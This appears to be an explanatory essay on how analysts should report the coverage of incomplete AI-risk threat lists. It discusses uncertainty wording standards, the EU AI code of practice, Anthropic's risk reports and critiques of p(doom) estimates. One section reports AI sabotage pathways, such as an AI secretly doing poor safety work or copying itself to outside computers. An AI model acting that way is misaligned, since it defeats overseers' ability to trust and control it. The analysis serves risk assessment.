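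Bars of equal length show shares well but hide differences in total risk. Suppose the analyst is confident that the four threats have a combined probability of 10%. The total risk is about 12% if coverage is 85%, and 20% if coverage is 50%. If the bars showed probabilities instead, the listed part would be the same length in both, and the unlisted part would grow from about 2% to 10%. Readers could then see that lower coverage raises the total risk without reducing the risk from biological attacks.

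### Official language for uncertainty

Several official bodies have rules for describing uncertainty, although none of the rules below produces a figure for coverage.

The IPCC uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood terms correspond to probabilities. For example, "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality, quantity and agreement of the evidence. An AI analyst could similarly call a catastrophic cyberattack "unlikely" and report low confidence in that judgment. But even high confidence in the estimate for one threat wouldn't show that the list of threats is complete, because experts might have excellent evidence about four threats and still have missed a fifth.

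The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) comes closer to addressing omissions. Under its 2018 guidance, assessors should, as far as they can, combine the uncertainties they have identified into one overall judgment. They should then describe any they couldn't quantify and make clear that the conclusion depends on assumptions about them. An AI analyst following this approach might write that the total risk is between 5% and 15%, assuming that faulty warning systems contribute nothing. This works for an omission the analyst knows about. The approach resembles the nuclear guidance in which incompleteness is a separate kind of uncertainty.

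US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines likelihood terms numerically. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. They must also explain their assumptions and consider alternative explanations, which gives them a reason to look for missing possibilities.

The three bodies define the same words differently:

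| Term | IPCC | EFSA | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | 5–20% |

A probability of 60% is "likely" in a US intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. Anyone who uses such terms for AI threats should print the numbers next to them.

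### How readers interpret words and ranges

Experiments support printing the numbers. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret IPCC sentences. People tended to read the likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official definitions.

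In the experiments reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020), people noticed when a figure was presented as uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. The experiments tested a concern some analysts may have, that a wide range will make readers distrust the whole report. There were five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, and the topics included immigration and global warming. Some participants read only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement in words that the figure was uncertain.

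This suggests that saying "our list covers 50% to 85% of the risk" may reduce trust in an analyst less than saying "our list may be incomplete". But neither study tested statements about missing scenarios. A coverage range describes dangers that may not have names, rather than possible errors in measuring something familiar like immigration.

In the car experiment described earlier, students overlooked the missing branches despite a warning that the tree was probably incomplete. Everyone received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it didn't prevent the oversight.

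Researchers could test directly whether reporting a coverage range helps readers. They could show one group the four weights alone, a second group the weights with a general warning, and a third group the weights with a coverage range of 50% to 85%, then ask everyone what share of all AI risk comes from biological attacks. If the coverage range works, more people in the third group than in the other two should answer between 20% and 34%.

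### What the EU's code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to assess "systemic" risks, which are specific to such models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. Three of these roughly match threats on the analyst's list of four. The analyst's other threat, a seizure of power, isn't one of the four required risks, although the code gives "concentration of power" as an example of a risk to consider.

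The code also requires developers to search for further risks, so its list is open. They start from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, which the code acknowledges can overlap. They must consider serious incidents, near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a notice about the start of enforcement on August 2, 2026, describes this panel as a body of 60 independent experts. The panel could therefore alert developers to a danger they had missed.

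The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to write "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, but sets no minimum number or level of detail. Developers then model how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a cell in a table of likelihood and impact, or a word such as "moderate". Two developers could therefore both follow the code but publish estimates that readers can't compare.

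Before releasing a model, a developer must send the AI Office a report. It has to describe how the developer looked for risks, the results of the modeling, and the estimated risks with and without safeguards. It also has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The report therefore gives readers much of what they need, but it doesn't have to include an estimate of coverage.

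The developer must judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, not just each risk on the list. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 1% a year, and its mutually exclusive scenarios add up to 0.6%. The overall risk is within the limit only if coverage is at least 60%. If coverage is between 50% and 85%, the overall risk is between about 0.7% and 1.2%.

The code requires a safety margin that allows for limitations in the assessment. Its examples are the past accuracy of similar assessments and tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. An incomplete list of scenarios is also a limitation, so a developer could use the margin to account for coverage and explain the margin's size in the report.

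### How one developer describes its list

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses four categories of catastrophic risk: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, AI systems that sabotage the organizations using them, and AI systems that greatly speed up research.

Anthropic says it looked for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, clearly involve AI, and seem plausible in light of history. It also considered whether work on one threat would help with others, and how much warning people would get. The company argues that concentrating on a few risks will produce better safeguards than a thin analysis of many. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a list chosen this way can't show how much risk lies outside it.

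The chapter on sabotage comes closest to a statement about coverage. It describes eight pathways, including an AI system that secretly does poor work on safety research and one that copies itself to outside computers. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody understands the full range of such risks deeply, but makes the narrower claim that these pathways and similar ones "collectively cover the vast majority of relevant risk".

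The company's claim about "the vast majority" of relevant risk refers to catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior by AI systems, not all risk from AI. It also includes unlisted pathways that involve similar risk factors and that the same safeguards would address, so it is mainly a claim that the safeguards deal with the right kinds of danger. The eight listed pathways alone might cover less. The company gives no number, so one reader might take "the vast majority" to mean 80% and another 99%, a twentyfold difference in the risk left over.

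The report is more specific about what would undermine its conclusions. A table in its sabotage chapter lists such circumstances, including weaker monitoring, a sudden jump in capabilities, and a new AI system scoring above 60% on a test of its ability to sabotage work without detection. The table doesn't include the discovery of an important new pathway, which would directly challenge the claim about coverage.

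A later report from Anthropic, in August 2026, divides the expected harm from misaligned AI into harm through the eight listed pathways, harm through other pathways, and harm from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered. Giving unlisted pathways their own category is an improvement because readers can see it and question it. Anthropic argues that the harm through these pathways is low, but much of the support for this comes from a search by Anthropic itself, which also wrote the list.

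The August report also shows that a list of priorities can omit major changes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, points out that offensive hacking isn't one of the company's four categories. Hacking therefore has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, although the post identifies it as the largest source of change in the report. None of the four ratings was above "low", but a reader who took them as a verdict on all the company's AI systems would leave out offensive hacking.

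### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

A complete description of the weights is of limited use if the numbers have no sound basis. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction lack such a basis. They reissued the essay in 2026, arguing that newer estimates are no more rigorous.

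Their argument starts from the premise that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, should be able to justify the decision to those who disagree. If the decision rests on a probability, someone has to explain where the probability came from.

Probability estimates can come from past experience or from theory. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction caused by AI. Scientists can use theory to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

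That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more.

Forecasters' records on other questions don't settle which of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. A common scoring method would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, so the second could exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without anyone noticing.

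This example is convincing for very small probabilities but less so for larger ones. Someone who assigns a 30% probability to events that happen 1% of the time will soon look wrong.

Unreliable estimates could also be too low. One commenter on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could reject the forecasts and still say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a defensible political principle but not evidence that the risk is small.

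Forecasters reply that governments have to judge how likely a danger is even if they refuse to use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a judgment about probability, and a vaguer one. Numbers make it easier to find out why people disagree and what would change their minds.

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will first shut down the US power grid for a day at 1%. A more worried person gives 10% and 80%. If the attack happens, each person's estimate of catastrophe can rise at most to their original probability of catastrophe divided by their probability of the attack. That limit is one in 10,000 for the skeptic, a hundredfold increase, but only 12.5% for the worried person, who already expected the attack. Both can see in advance that the attack could raise the skeptic's estimate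 by a much larger factor.

Forecasters also cite the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a success. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on February 11, while newspapers were still publishing conflicting predictions. But those forecasters could watch troop movements and only had to look a few weeks ahead, so their success is better evidence that forecasters can predict wars than that they can predict extinction.

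The reply justifies using probabilities to compare views and track changes in them, but not basing a law on a survey average. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly the method and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. They also recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including very low ones. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but points out that analysts don't have to ask experts to express it as a probability.

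### Unreliable numbers and incomplete lists

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. These estimates have complete coverage, because AI either causes extinction or does not, but they can still be unreliable.

Weights can also be reliable when their coverage is incomplete. A garage with 10,000 repair records could give very reliable figures for how many of its customers' cars had battery, fuel or ignition faults. But those figures leave out every car that its owner fixed at home. More records from the same garage would make the figures more precise, but would still leave out those cars.

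The two problems therefore need different work. Better data on biological attacks might improve the analyst's 4% estimate, but it wouldn't lead anyone to think of an accidental war. Adding accidental war to the list would raise its coverage but wouldn't make the 4% more reliable. If the analyst describes the results only as "highly uncertain", readers can't tell which kind of work is needed.

Coverage can suffer from both problems, because it is also a probability that people have to estimate partly by judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong. An analyst who reports coverage of 50% to 85% could likewise be wrong about both ends of that range.

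The report should give both the estimated range of coverage and the coverage at which its conclusion changes. A reader who thinks the experts were too optimistic, and that true coverage is only 30%, can still use the second figure.
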